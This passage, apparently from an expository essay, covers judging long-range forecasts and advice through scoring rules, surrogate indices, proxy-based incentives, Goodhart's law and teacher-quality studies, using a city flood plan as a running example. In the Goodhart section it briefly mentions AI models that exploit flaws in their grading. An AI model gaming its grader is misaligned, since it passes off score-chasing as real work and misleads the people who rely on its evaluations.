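The second term doesn't depend on the report, and the first is smallest when p = q, so an honest report gives the best expected score. A rule with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*. Scoring by the distance between forecast and result is not proper, because a forecaster who believes 70% does best by reporting 100%.

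If q is the true probability, the formula also separates skill from luck. For an event with a true probability of 70%, the luck term is 0.21 for everyone, and a forecaster who reports 60% adds only 0.01 to it. Differences between good forecasters are therefore small compared with the noise. Suppose two forecasters answer the same questions, their scores differ by 0.02 on average, and the difference varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.2. The number of questions needed is

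n = (1.96 × 0.2 / 0.02)² ≈ 384

and twice that for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. These must again be independent questions, not ten about one election, but a busy forecaster can answer that many in a few years.

Skill is harder to detect in long-range forecasts of rare events. Suppose one adviser correctly estimates a 10% chance of a city's design storm within twenty years, and another estimates 20%. The second adviser's error might double what the city is willing to spend, but it worsens the expected Brier score by only 0.01. The difference between the advisers' scores for a single city has a standard deviation of 0.06, so it would take about 138 cities with unrelated weather, each watched for twenty years, to show which adviser was right.

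### Does forecasting skill last, and does it reach far ahead?

Some people have real skill at forecasting short-term questions. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers for a US intelligence forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015. Most of the questions concerned world politics and resolved within about a year. The project labelled the best 2% each year "superforecasters". According to Tetlock and Gardner's *Superforecasting* (2015), about 70% of them kept that rank the following year, and the correlation between forecasters' results in successive years was about 0.65.

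No study of mutual funds has found comparable persistence. But part of the 70% may come from the project putting superforecasters on teams with one another, which probably helped them. If scores followed a bell curve, a correlation of 0.65 would by itself keep only about 27% of the top 2% in that group.

Nobody has followed them for long enough to know whether they could also forecast accurately twenty years ahead. The closest evidence comes from forecasts that Tetlock collected from specialists and generalists in 1988 and 1997, looking 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Tetlock and colleagues (2023) scored them in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. They chose subjects that change slowly, to give the forecasters a fair chance. Specialists beat generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes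 to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead on subjects where expertise had given no advantage at short range.

That last finding gives some, but weak, support to using short-range results as a guide to long-range ones within a single subject. Few countries acquire nuclear weapons in 25 years, and all the forecasts are tested against the same course of history. The finding also compares kinds of experts on kinds of subjects, so it doesn't establish that the individuals who do best on one-year questions also do best on 25-year ones.

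Skill at forecasting a year ahead probably carries over somewhat to forecasting decades ahead. A good one-year forecaster starts from how often similar events have happened, avoids overconfidence and weighs evidence on both sides, which also helps in forecasting a flood in 2046. But short-range questions also reward following the news closely, which is no use over twenty years, and they rarely test whether someone understands the slow causes that dominate over decades. An adviser with an excellent record of forecasting next year's building costs therefore deserves some trust on the budget for the flood gate, but rather less on the sea level it will face.

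AI systems can answer far more questions than people can, which makes their short-range skill easier to measure. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which tests models and people on events that haven't happened yet. Testing on past events is quicker, but a model's training data may contain the answers. In October 2025 the institute reported a Brier score of about 0.08 for superforecasters and 0.10 for the best language model, after adjusting for the difficulty of the questions. It projected that models would catch up around the end of 2026, and developers have released much stronger models since. But the test began in 2024, so no forecast in those results covered more than about fifteen months. Models may pass the best human forecasters on ForecastBench years before anyone can check a twenty-year forecast by either.

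### What judges do with a result once they have it

When results do arrive, people tend to read too much into them. In *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) gave students descriptions of medical decisions and gambles, including what the decision maker knew at the time, and varied only the outcome. The students rated the thinking as better when the outcome was good, although most said when asked that the outcome shouldn't count.

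Results matter if the judge knows less than the decision maker did. Suppose good advisers' plans succeed 60% of the time and poor advisers' plans 50%, and a judge thinks an adviser is equally likely to be good or poor. One success should raise the judge's estimate that the adviser is good from 50% to about 55%. The judge shows outcome bias by changing the estimate much more than that, or by changing it at all after already seeing everything the adviser saw.

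The same mistake costs companies money. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2001), in *Are CEOs Rewarded for Luck?*, studied changes in company performance that chief executives could not have caused, such as those due to the world oil price. Executives' pay rose with this lucky performance about as much as with performance in general. The effect was weaker in companies with a large shareholder on the board, which suggests that poor oversight explains part of it. Oil executives may also get better offers elsewhere when oil is expensive, and shareholders may want an executive who responds quickly to the price, but neither of these more innocent explanations shows why closer oversight should reduce the effect.

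Economists have a standard answer to what the board should do instead. Holmström (1979), in *Moral Hazard and Observability*, studied an employer who sees a result x but not the worker's effort a, and asked when it is worth basing pay on a second signal y as well. The answer is whenever y reveals something about effort that x does not. In symbols, y is worthless only if the joint probability of the two signals splits into

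f(x, y | a) = g(x, y) × h(x, a)

so that, once the employer knows x, the signal y has no further bearing on a. This is the *informativeness principle*, and it covers signals that the worker can't influence. An executive has no effect on the oil price, but a profit of $1 billion is evidence of hard work when oil is cheap and of very little when oil is expensive. Pay should therefore depend on profit and the oil price together, with a high price counting against the executive.

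By this principle, the flood adviser's fee in 2046 should depend on how bad the storms were as well as on the damage. The engineers' 2026 opinion of the memo should also still count, because a single noisy result can't replace what a careful reader could see in the reasoning. The employer in Holmström's model knows exactly how each signal depends on effort, but the city's engineers would need data on past cases to learn how closely a well-argued memo or an accurate storm model is associated with a dry city twenty years later.

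## When proxy measures predict late results

In some fields, researchers can use past cases to estimate how well early measures predict a late outcome. A proxy becomes a *surrogate* when they use that estimated relationship to predict how an action will affect the outcome. They first estimate the relationship from data on people whose outcomes are already known. Then they run a short experiment with the new action, see how it changes the same early measures, and convert those changes into a predicted effect on the outcome.

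Suppose a school district wants to know whether smaller classes would help more pupils finish high school. In old records, the graduation rate is 0.4 percentage points higher for each extra point in maths and 0.6 percentage points higher for each extra point in reading, with the other score held fixed. In a one-year experiment, smaller classes raise maths scores by 5 points and reading scores by 2. Years before these pupils are old enough to graduate, the district can predict that smaller classes would raise the graduation rate by 5 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.6 = 3.2 percentage points.

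### What must be true for the prediction to work

The biostatistician Prentice (1989) gave the best-known condition in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*. Let W record whether a person received the treatment, S the surrogate and Y the outcome. The condition is

P(Y | S, W) = P(Y | S)

Once researchers know a person's surrogate, also knowing whether the person was treated does not help them predict the outcome. A pupil who scores 70 after a year in a small class must be exactly as likely to graduate as one who scores 70 after a year in a large class.

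A single measure rarely meets this condition. Small classes might also teach pupils to concentrate, which could help them graduate without raising their scores. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, therefore combine many early measures into one forecast, the *surrogate index*:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

This is the average outcome of past people with early results s and background characteristics x, such as age or previous earnings. Each person in the new experiment gets the forecast that fits their own early results. If the experimenters assigned the treatment at random, the predicted long-term effect is

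E[μ(S, X) | W = 1] − E[μ(S, X) | W = 0]

or the average forecast for treated people minus the average forecast for the control group. It equals the true effect under three assumptions. In the symbols below, ⊥ means "is independent of", and Y(1) and Y(0) are the outcomes a person would have with and without the treatment.

- *Unconfoundedness*: W ⊥ (Y(0), Y(1), S(0), S(1)) | X. Among people with the same background in the experiment, those who got the treatment would not have done better or worse anyway. Random assignment ensures this.
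- *Surrogacy*: W ⊥ Y | S, X. This is Prentice's condition with background characteristics added. It requires the treatment's whole effect to pass through the measured surrogates.
- *Comparability*: D ⊥ Y | S, X, where D says which data set a person comes from. People with the same early results and background must have the same prospects in the old records as in the new experiment.

The data can't show whether these assumptions hold. Athey and colleagues prove that the three assumptions together have no testable consequences when, as here, the old records don't include the treatment and the new experiment doesn't include the outcome. If surrogacy fails and the outcome can take any value, the data are compatible with an effect of any size, so a limit has to come from outside knowledge. If half the people in the experiment got the treatment, and the part of its effect that doesn't pass through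 the surrogates is at most c, then the prediction is wrong by at most c.

### Tests against results that are already in

Researchers can check the method on old experiments by hiding the late results and trying to predict them. Athey and colleagues did this with Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN), a 1980s California programme that helped welfare recipients find work. At the Riverside site, researchers randomly assigned 4,405 people to the programme and 1,040 to a control group, then followed them for 36 quarters, or nine years. The programme raised average employment over those years by 6.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.2.

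For the test, Athey and colleagues set aside the long-term results from Riverside. They used data on 13,725 people at three other sites to estimate how early results relate to late ones, ignoring who had been in the programme there. Six quarters of data on employment, earnings and welfare payments were enough to predict an effect close to the real nine-year one. The prediction's standard error was also 35% smaller than the direct estimate's, because a forecast based on early results leaves out later ups and downs unrelated to the programme. According to the World Bank's Development Impact blog, a single quarter of employment data did not work well.

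The result is impressive because people in Riverside differed considerably from those at the other sites. But the outcome was an average over all 36 quarters, including the six that served as surrogates, which made it easier to predict. Lal, Imbens and Hull (2026), in *Long-Term Causal Inference with Many Noisy Proxies*, used the same programme for a harder test, predicting its effect on employment in the ninth year alone. Assuming that the average effect of the first eight years would continue gave an estimate outside the confidence interval of the true effect. Adding more quarters and more kinds of data brought a surrogate index's estimate closer. The estimate improved when the data covered eight years instead of four, but using eight years of data to predict the ninth saves only one year.

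*Estimating Long-Term Treatment Effects without Long-Term Outcome Data* reports the broadest test outside business. It compares surrogate predictions with the effects eventually found in nine long-running experiments in poor countries. The predictions were too low by 0.05 standard deviations on average, regardless of the statistical technique. This was probably in part because the surrogates missed some of the ways the programmes helped. The predictions' standard errors were about half those of the full experiments. The paper suggests treating such a prediction as a reasonable lower bound on a positive effect.

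That paper also found that a model which predicted outcomes accurately in the old records did not give less biased estimates of a programme's effect. Predicting who will do well is a different problem from predicting what a programme will change. The evidence on whether the bias grows with longer waits was inconclusive.

A surrogate index can also help decide whom to treat. *Targeting for Long-Term Outcomes* (2020) studied discounts for newspaper subscribers and found that, after the first month, estimates from the index were indistinguishable from those based on actual revenue over 18 months. Targeting subscribers by their revenue in the first one to six months did not detectably improve on the existing policy. Early revenue alone is a poor guide to a discount's value because the discount costs money immediately and pays off only if the customer stays.

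### The heart drugs that worked on the proxy

Heart-attack survivors whose hearts often produce extra, irregular beats are more likely to die suddenly. In the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppress these beats, expecting to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs did so. Its investigators first gave patients a drug. For the main comparison, they randomly assigned those whose irregular beats it had suppressed to the drug or a placebo, so everyone in the comparison had already shown the early improvement.

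Echt and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1991. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. The drugs were supposed to prevent deaths from irregular rhythms and cardiac arrest, but 43 patients in the drug group died from these causes, compared with 16 in the placebo group.

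The likely explanation is that the drugs could set off a fatal rhythm in a damaged heart, and counting irregular beats didn't detect that danger. Because the drugs also affected survival in ways the count didn't capture, a low count in a patient taking one of them didn't indicate the same risk of death as a low count in an untreated patient. When an action improves a proxy but worsens the outcome, or the other way round, the result is called a *sign reversal* or, among statisticians, the *surrogate paradox*. Doctors had good evidence that the beats predicted death and that the drugs suppressed the beats, but it was wrong to conclude from this that the drugs would prevent deaths.

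### Cancer drugs approved on early measures

Since 1992 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has been able to grant *accelerated approval* to a drug for a serious disease if the drug improves a measure "reasonably likely to predict" a real benefit. For cancer drugs, that measure is often tumour shrinkage or the time before the disease worsens. The drug's maker must then run further trials to confirm the benefit.

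A treatment can improve a proxy measure without improving survival. In 2008, the FDA gave bevacizumab accelerated approval for advanced breast cancer after a trial in which adding it to chemotherapy doubled the median time before the disease worsened or the patient died, from 5.9 to 11.8 months. Patients who received it did not live measurably longer. Later trials found smaller delays and again no gain in survival, and the FDA withdrew the approval in 2011.

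In *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval*, Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff (2024) followed 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017. More than five years later, confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for 20 of them, or 43%. The FDA had converted 29 of the 46 to regular approval, ten were off the market for that use, and seven were still undecided. Of all 48 conversions of accelerated approvals granted from 2013 to 2023, only 19 were based on longer survival. Another 28 were based on tumour shrinkage or delayed worsening of the disease, which are also proxy measures.

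Some of the other 26 uses may still be beneficial, since some trials were unfinished and patients in a control group often switch to the new drug when their disease worsens, which hides part of any difference in survival. Waiting for proof would also have kept the 20 beneficial treatments from patients for years. Still, trials confirmed the predicted benefit less than half the time, so an early measure like this is a reason to run a trial but a weak substitute for its result.

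### A hidden common cause

Surrogacy can fail even if an action's whole effect passes through the surrogate. As Bibaut, Kallus and Lal (2024) explain in *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices*, Prentice's condition also requires that nothing unmeasured influences both the surrogate and the outcome. For example, patients in good general health may have tumours that shrink more on a cancer drug, and may also live longer for other reasons. Estimates from past records of how much shrinking a tumour extends life would then be too high.

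*Long-Term Causal Inference with Imperfect Surrogates using Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Kallus and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a video-streaming service. People with more free time watch more and are also less likely to cancel, so the records overstate how much extra viewing helps retain customers. A prediction based on viewing can even have the wrong sign. Suppose a service has 800 loyal customers, of whom 1% cancel each year, and 200 doubtful ones, of whom 30% cancel. A redesign leads the loyal customers to watch two more hours a week, with no effect on their cancellations, but leads the doubtful customers to watch one hour less, and their cancellation rate rises to 35%. Average viewing rises by 1.4 hours a week, but annual cancellations rise from 68 to 78.

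### Actions that continue, and relations that change

Surrogates can also mislead when a treatment continues after they are measured. A training course ends, and its later effects may plausibly all pass through the skills and jobs that people have soon afterwards. But a daily medicine or a permanent change to a website keeps acting after the measurement. *Inferring the Long-Term Causal Effects of Long-Term Treatments from Short-Term Experiments* (Tran, Bibaut and Kallus, 2024) shows that in such cases a surrogate index estimates the effect of a treatment that stops when the surrogates are measured. The paper proposes using the experiment to estimate how people's situations change from one period to the next under the new treatment, then projecting those changes forward. This works if the measurements describe each person's situation fully enough and the treatment's effect on these changes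 stays the same over time. A flood gate also keeps acting, and observing it through five years of small storms reveals little about how its effects will develop once it is old and the sea is higher.

Comparability fails when the new action differs in kind from the old ones. Athey and colleagues imagine an analyst who studies informative advertisements and finds that people who click usually buy. If the next advertisement is clickbait, many people click without any interest in the product, so the analyst predicts too many sales. Measuring the time people spend on the seller's site as well would help, because disappointed visitors leave quickly. The relation between the proxy and the later result can also shift when conditions change or when people start working to improve the proxy itself.

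### What online platforms have found

Online platforms have the most experience with these predictions. They care whether people will still be using a service in six months or a year, but a platform with more than ten million monthly users runs 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year and can't run each one for that long. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities agreed on at a one-day workshop.

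The experts considered it rare for an effect to change direction over time. In 95% of 200 experiments at Netflix, the company would have made the same decision after two weeks as after two months. Researchers at Microsoft could not find any experiment in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction. But effects often change in size. When Pinterest added notification badges, daily use rose by 7% at first but by only 2.5% in the long run.

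The experts also found it hard to beat an *autosurrogate*, an early reading of the outcome itself, such as activity in the first week as a guide to activity after six months. Projecting the early effect forward failed in the GAIN test, but there Lal and colleagues asked whether the predicted effect was the right size. The platforms mostly ask whether early and late results would lead to the same decision, and an estimate can support the right choice even if it is far too large. Even for decisions, the experts expected autosurrogates to do poorly for rare events such as travel bookings, and for new products or radical changes.

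The exceptions mostly involve quality, prices or getting more revenue from users. Facebook ranked posts for a random group of users without some of its usual quality filters, including those against clickbait. After one month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts and other items, but after two years they were less active than other users. In another Facebook experiment, sending only relevant notifications reduced the time people spent on the service at first but increased it after a year. When YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but up after three months. A plausible reason is that people click immediately but lose trust slowly, so a short experiment ends before most of the trust is lost.

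The music service Pandora ran a 21-month experiment on how many advertisements to play. The effect kept its sign, but it could be more than twice as large after a year as after two months. Researchers also estimated the long-term effect from ordinary records, without using the random assignment. These estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign, even with elaborate statistical controls.

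This evidence is encouraging but narrower than it looks. Two months is a short time, and matching decisions is a fairly easy test if many of the changes made little difference. Teams usually stop experiments early when the effects are very large, so the long experiments leave out many of those changes. Sigerson and colleagues say that systematic public evidence on how effects develop is scarce. The experts thought that published work exaggerates how common reversals are because reversals are more interesting. They are probably right, but nobody outside the companies can count the unpublished experiments.

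### Repairing the estimates

A company that has run many experiments can use them to avoid the problem of the hidden common cause. In each experiment, the company chose at random who got the change, so free time can't explain why the treated group both watched more and stayed longer. By comparing the experiments, analysts can estimate how much a change in viewing alters cancellations. The experts preferred relationships estimated this way to those estimated from ordinary records.

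Chance differences between groups still complicate the comparison. If one group happens to contain more keen viewers, its early viewing and later loyalty will both look better, and analysts may mistake this coincidence for an effect. To avoid this, Bibaut and colleagues split each group at random and take the early measure from one part and the outcome from the other, so that the same coincidence can't affect both.

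An index of proxy measures estimated only from experiments needs at least as many long experiments as it has components, and most organisations have too few. The experiments must also be of the same type. Sigerson and colleagues warn that an index learned from changes to notifications could be very misleading about changes to rankings.

Imprecise measures cause a different error, which Lal and colleagues analyse. Suppose that the true surrogate is something nobody can observe directly, such as customer satisfaction, and that analysts have k imperfect measures of it. A standard regression then recovers only a fraction of the true long-term effect:

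k × σ_S² / (k × σ_S² + σ_E²)

Here σ_S² is the variance of the true surrogate and σ_E² is the variance of the error in each measure. If the two are equal, one measure recovers half of the effect and nine recover 90%. The formula assumes independent errors, but nine engineers who grade a flood memo will probably make some of the same mistakes, so averaging their grades would help less than the formula implies. When there are many measures, Lal and colleagues recommend techniques such as ridge regression, which keeps all of them but shrinks their weights so that chance patterns count for less.

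*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) adjusts for a hidden common cause of the surrogates and the late outcome when past experiments aren't available. In job training, for example, ability may affect both a person's early jobs and later earnings. The method needs two further signs of ability or motivation, such as a test before the training and a survey of confidence afterwards, to separate the hidden trait's influence from that of the early jobs. On data from Job Corps, a US training programme, its estimates came close to the experimental results in cases where the ordinary surrogate index was biased. It still assumes that training affects earnings only through the surrogates. No statistical technique can estimate an effect that bypasses them if no data set records both the treatment and the outcome.

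### Too few comparable cases

Surrogates have worked under conditions that are rare in strategy and policy. The platforms predict only a few months ahead and can draw on thousands of similar experiments. GAIN's outcomes covered nine years, but the programme was one of many that try to get people into work, and each site enrolled thousands. A flood plan, by contrast, covers one city, and its outcome takes twenty years to appear.

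To build a surrogate index for flood plans, researchers would need records from many cities, with the same early measurements for each plan and the losses over the following two decades. Cities don't choose their defences at random, and wealth could be a hidden common cause in the records, since rich cities may build better levees and also recover faster from floods. Learning an index of five early measures from experiments alone would take at least five twenty-year experiments. Any plan with twenty years of results in 2026 dates from 2006 or earlier, when seas were lower.

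Many policy choices also resemble the platforms' exceptions, in that their early and late effects are opposite. Putting off levee repairs improves next year's budget but leaves the damage for later, much as weaker clickbait filters raised activity before they reduced it. Buying out a low-lying district costs the city money now and benefits it later, when a storm comes.

Surrogates are more promising for the parts of a plan that recur often and give results sooner. A regional authority with hundreds of pumps could learn which inspection readings predict a breakdown within two years, and test a new maintenance schedule on half of the pumps. It could not learn this way whether the city should have built the gate. Cities could at least start recording how engineers graded each memo, what inspectors found after five years, and what the floods eventually cost, so that later graders can learn from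 these records.

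## What happens when work is rewarded on a proxy

Suppose the regional authority finds that pumps with low vibration readings rarely break down. It can safely use the readings to decide which pumps to replace. But if it starts paying maintenance crews for low readings, the crews have a reason to do anything that lowers a reading, whether or not it prevents a breakdown. The old records can't show how well the readings will predict breakdowns after that, because they come from a time when nobody was paid to lower the readings.

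### Ten hours of work

Suppose a flood adviser has ten hours to divide between visible work, such as improving a memo's maps, and lasting work, such as checking whether the soil can support higher levees. An hour of visible work adds 1 to the adviser's score and 1 to the outcome. An hour of lasting work adds 0.5 to the score and 3 to the outcome.

Among workers who split their time in the same way, score and outcome are perfectly correlated. Someone who spends five hours on each kind of work gets a score of 7.5 and an outcome of 20, while someone who spends three hours on each gets a score of 4.5 and an outcome of 12.

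The employer then starts paying by the score. Ten hours of visible work score 10 and ten hours of lasting work score 5, so a worker who wants the most pay does only visible work. The outcome falls from 20, under the earlier even split, to 10. Ten hours of lasting work would have produced 30. The analyst's finding was true of people who worked longer hours, but not of people who changed their mix of work, because each hour moved from lasting to visible work adds 0.5 to the score and subtracts 2 from the outcome.

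Suppose the graders then start checking the soil analysis, so that an hour of lasting work adds 1.2 to the score. The score is still a poor measure of value, since lasting work is worth three times as much as visible work but adds only a fifth more to the score. But the highest possible score is now 12, which requires spending all ten hours on lasting work and produces an outcome of 30. Any score above 1 for an hour of lasting work would have the same effect.

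The switch is abrupt because the tenth hour of each kind of work is worth as much as the first. With diminishing returns, the distortion changes gradually. Let the outcome be √v + 3√l, where v is hours of visible work and l is hours of lasting work. The best split of ten hours is one visible and nine lasting, which gives an outcome of 10. A worker paid on √v + 0.5√l spends only two hours on lasting work, and the outcome is 7.1. Raising the 0.5 to 1.2 increases lasting work to about six hours and the outcome to 9.3.

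### What makes a measure good for paying people

Baker (1992) showed in *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* that basing pay on something other than the employer's real objective generally fails to produce the best possible work, even from a worker who doesn't mind risk. How well such pay works depends on whether the worker's effort affects the measure in the same way as it affects the objective.

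In a simple version of his model, a worker sees what kind of situation has come up and then decides how much effort to make. An extra unit of effort adds V′ to the outcome and P′ to the measure, and both vary with the situation. If effort e costs the worker e²/2 and the pay is b for each point, the worker chooses e = b × P′. The best rate of pay is

b = E[V′P′] / E[P′²]

where E is the average over situations. Even at that rate, the employer and worker together get only this share of the greatest possible net value:

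(E[V′P′])² / (E[V′²] × E[P′²])

The share is 100% only if P′ is proportional to V′. For example, suppose two situations are equally common and have the numbers from the ten-hour example. In the first, effort adds 1 to both the score and the outcome. In the second, it adds 0.5 to the score and 3 to the outcome. The share is then 50%. If effort in the second situation added 1.2 to the score instead of 0.5, the share would be 87%.

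A measure can therefore predict well and still be useless for setting pay. New pumps vibrate less than old ones and break down less often, so vibration readings might predict breakdowns very well even if nothing a crew does to lower them makes a pump more reliable. A measure that depends heavily on luck will predict poorly, but paying workers on it can still direct their effort well if they can tolerate uncertain pay. This requires that different kinds of effort change the measure in the same proportions as they change the real outcome.

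### The case for weak incentives

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, asked what an employer should do when nobody can measure part of the work. One of their examples was a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would drill the basic skills in the tests and drop activities that encouraged curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

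In their model, a worker divides effort between tasks at a personal cost C. With two tasks, of which the employer can measure only task 1, the best rate of pay for task 1 is

α₁ = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + r × σ² × (C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the employer's gains from a little more effort on each task. The subscripted Cs are second derivatives of the cost, and C₁₂ shows how much effort on one task makes effort on the other more costly. The denominator reduces pay when the worker dislikes risk (r) and the measure is noisy (σ²).

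The new part of the formula is the numerator, where C₁₂/C₂₂ is the amount of unmeasured work the worker gives up for each extra unit of measured work. If an hour of measured work is worth 1, an hour of unmeasured work is worth 3, and each extra measured hour displaces 0.2 unmeasured hours, the numerator is 1 − 3 × 0.2 = 0.4. If it displaces a third of an hour, the best rate of pay for measured work is zero. If it displaces more than that, the employer should penalise measured work, even though the work is valuable and the measure may be perfectly accurate. If doing one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the employer should pay more for the measured one.

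Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to home renovation. A homeowner can easily check whether a builder finishes on time, but can't measure attention to detail or helpful advice. They assume that builders will put in a certain amount of effort without a bonus, and that any effort spent on speed is taken away from quality. If the job is worthless without some attention to quality, the best contract is a fixed price with no bonus for speed, because any bonus would lead the builder to put all their effort into speed.

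They suggest two other remedies. An employer can put the easily measured tasks into one job with strong incentives and the rest into another with weak ones. The city might pay one adviser for the accuracy of the building-cost estimates and give another a flat fee for recommending a plan. The employer can also let the worker own the long-term result. At the time, McDonald's and Burger King franchise owners paid at most 10% of sales in royalties and kept the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no bonus for profit or sales. On this theory, franchise owners can have strong short-term incentives because they also lose if the restaurant declines. The pattern fits the theory but doesn't prove it, since companies may have other reasons to pay their managers a salary.

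A fixed wage works only if people do reasonably good work without a bonus. The nearest equivalent to a fixed wage for AI systems is to use a score only for monitoring, not for training.

### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote of monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when policymakers use it for control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern later gave Goodhart's law its best-known wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her wording is too strong, since rewarding the improved score in the ten-hour example produced the best possible outcome. It also covers several different problems, four of which Manheim and Garrabrant distinguished in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018).

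When people pick the work with the highest score, they select partly for luck in the scoring. The same effect makes the best of many fund managers look skilled. Suppose a city picks the highest-scoring memo out of fifty. If the graders' errors vary as much as the memos' real quality, and both follow bell curves, a memo that scores 4 points above average is probably only about 2 points better than average. It is still the best choice, and more graders would make the score more reliable.

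A proxy fails at extreme values when its relationship to quality holds only within the range people have seen. Memos that consider five flood scenarios may be better than those that consider two, but a memo with 5,000 could be unreadable. Searching harder for high scores makes it more likely that memos will fall outside the familiar range. Adding graders of the same kind won't help if they all learned from ordinary memos.

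A proxy can also predict the outcome without causing it. If careful advisers tend to write long appendices, a city that demands long appendices will get them, but the advice won't be any more careful. The most serious example is the heart drugs that suppressed irregular beats but increased deaths, a mistake that only an experiment measuring deaths could expose.

Finally, people who know the measure may deliberately game it. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who was caught in 1989 giving her geography students answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating. Managers do something similar when they cut useful spending to meet an earnings target, as do AI models that exploit flaws in their grading. Audits and unfamiliar questions help, but collecting more of the same scores does not.

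### Calculus at the Air Force Academy

Teaching offers unusually good evidence because exam results arrive within months and researchers can follow the students for years. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, studied 10,534 students who attended the US Air Force Academy between 2000 and 2007. The academy assigns students at random to professors in its compulsory courses, so good students can't seek out good professors. Everyone who takes introductory calculus must also take later courses that depend on it, including more calculus, physics and several kinds of engineering. Professors in those courses are also assigned at random.

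The grading also suited the study because a lenient professor had little chance to raise students' marks. All calculus students in a semester took the same exam, and one professor marked question 1 for everybody, another marked question 2, and so on. Professors set no quizzes of their own.

Carrell and West estimated two effects for each calculus professor: λ¹, on students' calculus scores, and λ², on the same students' scores in later courses. A professor one standard deviation better than average on either measure raised the corresponding scores by about 0.05 standard deviations. These effects are small, but the professors who did well on one measure were generally not those who did well on the other. Carrell and West then split the later effect into two parts:

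λ² = ρ × λ¹ + φ

Here ρ is the share of the calculus gain that persists, and φ is anything useful that the calculus exam did not measure. The estimate of ρ was −0.14, which would mean that professors who raised calculus scores lowered later scores slightly.

Professors with more than three years of teaching had results 0.79 standard deviations lower in calculus and 0.66 higher in later courses than less experienced professors. On all six student evaluation questions that Carrell and West report, including how much students thought they had learned, higher ratings were associated with better calculus scores and worse later results. The professor whose students did worst in later courses, relative to expectations, ranked sixth in student evaluations and seventh in calculus results.

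Carrell and West conclude that professors who excel at raising current scores harm their students' later performance, but their evidence for harm is weaker than this conclusion suggests. The estimated covariance between professors' effects on current and later performance is −0.0004, with a 95% interval from −0.0051 to 0.0043. Given how much professors varied on each measure, a covariance outside roughly ±0.0026 would be impossible, so the interval is consistent with every correlation from perfectly negative to perfectly positive. The estimates for individual professors do show a strong negative rank correlation, −0.68, but those estimates come from the same model. Because the two sets of estimates are nearly mirror images, anything associated with high values of one tends to be associated with low values of the other, so the findings on experience and evaluations are not separate confirmations.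 It is safer to conclude that the study found no sign of professors' success in calculus carrying over to later performance.

Some classes did better in calculus than their students' backgrounds and their professor's usual results would suggest, perhaps because the students worked well together. That advantage carried over almost completely to later courses. A class's calculus score therefore helped predict its later performance, but the part of the score due to the professor apparently did not, so rewarding professors for higher scores might not improve later performance.

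Carrell and West could only speculate about the reasons. Professors saw the exam in advance, and inexperienced ones may have taught mainly what it covered while others taught the subject more broadly. Students whose professors taught to the test may have formed poor study habits or overestimated their ability. Disappointing calculus grades may also have led students to work harder later, in which case some of the apparent "deep learning" had little to do with good teaching.

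### Teachers who raised test scores and earnings

Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2014), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II*, reached a much more favourable conclusion about test scores. They linked the school records of more than a million children in a large US city to their tax records as adults. They measured each teacher's *value added*, the teacher's effect on test scores after allowing for pupils' earlier scores and other characteristics, and asked whether pupils of teachers with high value added did better as adults.

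Pupils who spent one year between grades 4 and 8 with a teacher one standard deviation better than average at raising test scores were 0.82 percentage points more likely to attend college at age 20, compared with an average of 37%. They also earned 1.3% more at age 28 and were less likely to have children as teenagers.

The city did not assign pupils to teachers at random, so Chetty and colleagues checked the result using staff changes. When a strong fourth-grade teacher leaves a school, the next year's fourth-graders have weaker teaching on average than the previous year's but are otherwise similar. This comparison gave almost the same effect on college attendance, 0.86 percentage points. It was too imprecise to give a useful estimate of the effect on earnings, so the 1.3% earnings figure depends on the assumption that the statistical controls captured every relevant difference between pupils.

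Teachers' effects on test scores faded rapidly in later grades, but their effect on pupils' later earnings was about as large as one would predict from the original gain in scores. A researcher who checked pupils' scores two years later would have wrongly concluded that most of the benefit had disappeared.

The study also estimates how much of the possible gain a noisy proxy can capture. Suppose a school district replaced the worst 5% of teachers with average ones. If it knew each teacher's true value added, the first year's pupils would gain $407,000 per class in lifetime earnings, in present value. Choosing teachers by one year of test scores would produce a gain of $226,000, or 56% of that. Using three years of scores would raise the gain to $266,000, and using ten years would raise it only to $279,000, because teachers' performance changes over time.

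### Why the studies disagree

The tests measured different things. Reading and arithmetic are useful in nearly every later subject and job, so even drilling them may have lasting benefits. A calculus exam tests a narrow set of techniques, which students can learn to apply without understanding the ideas they will need in an engineering course. Academy professors also knew the questions beforehand.

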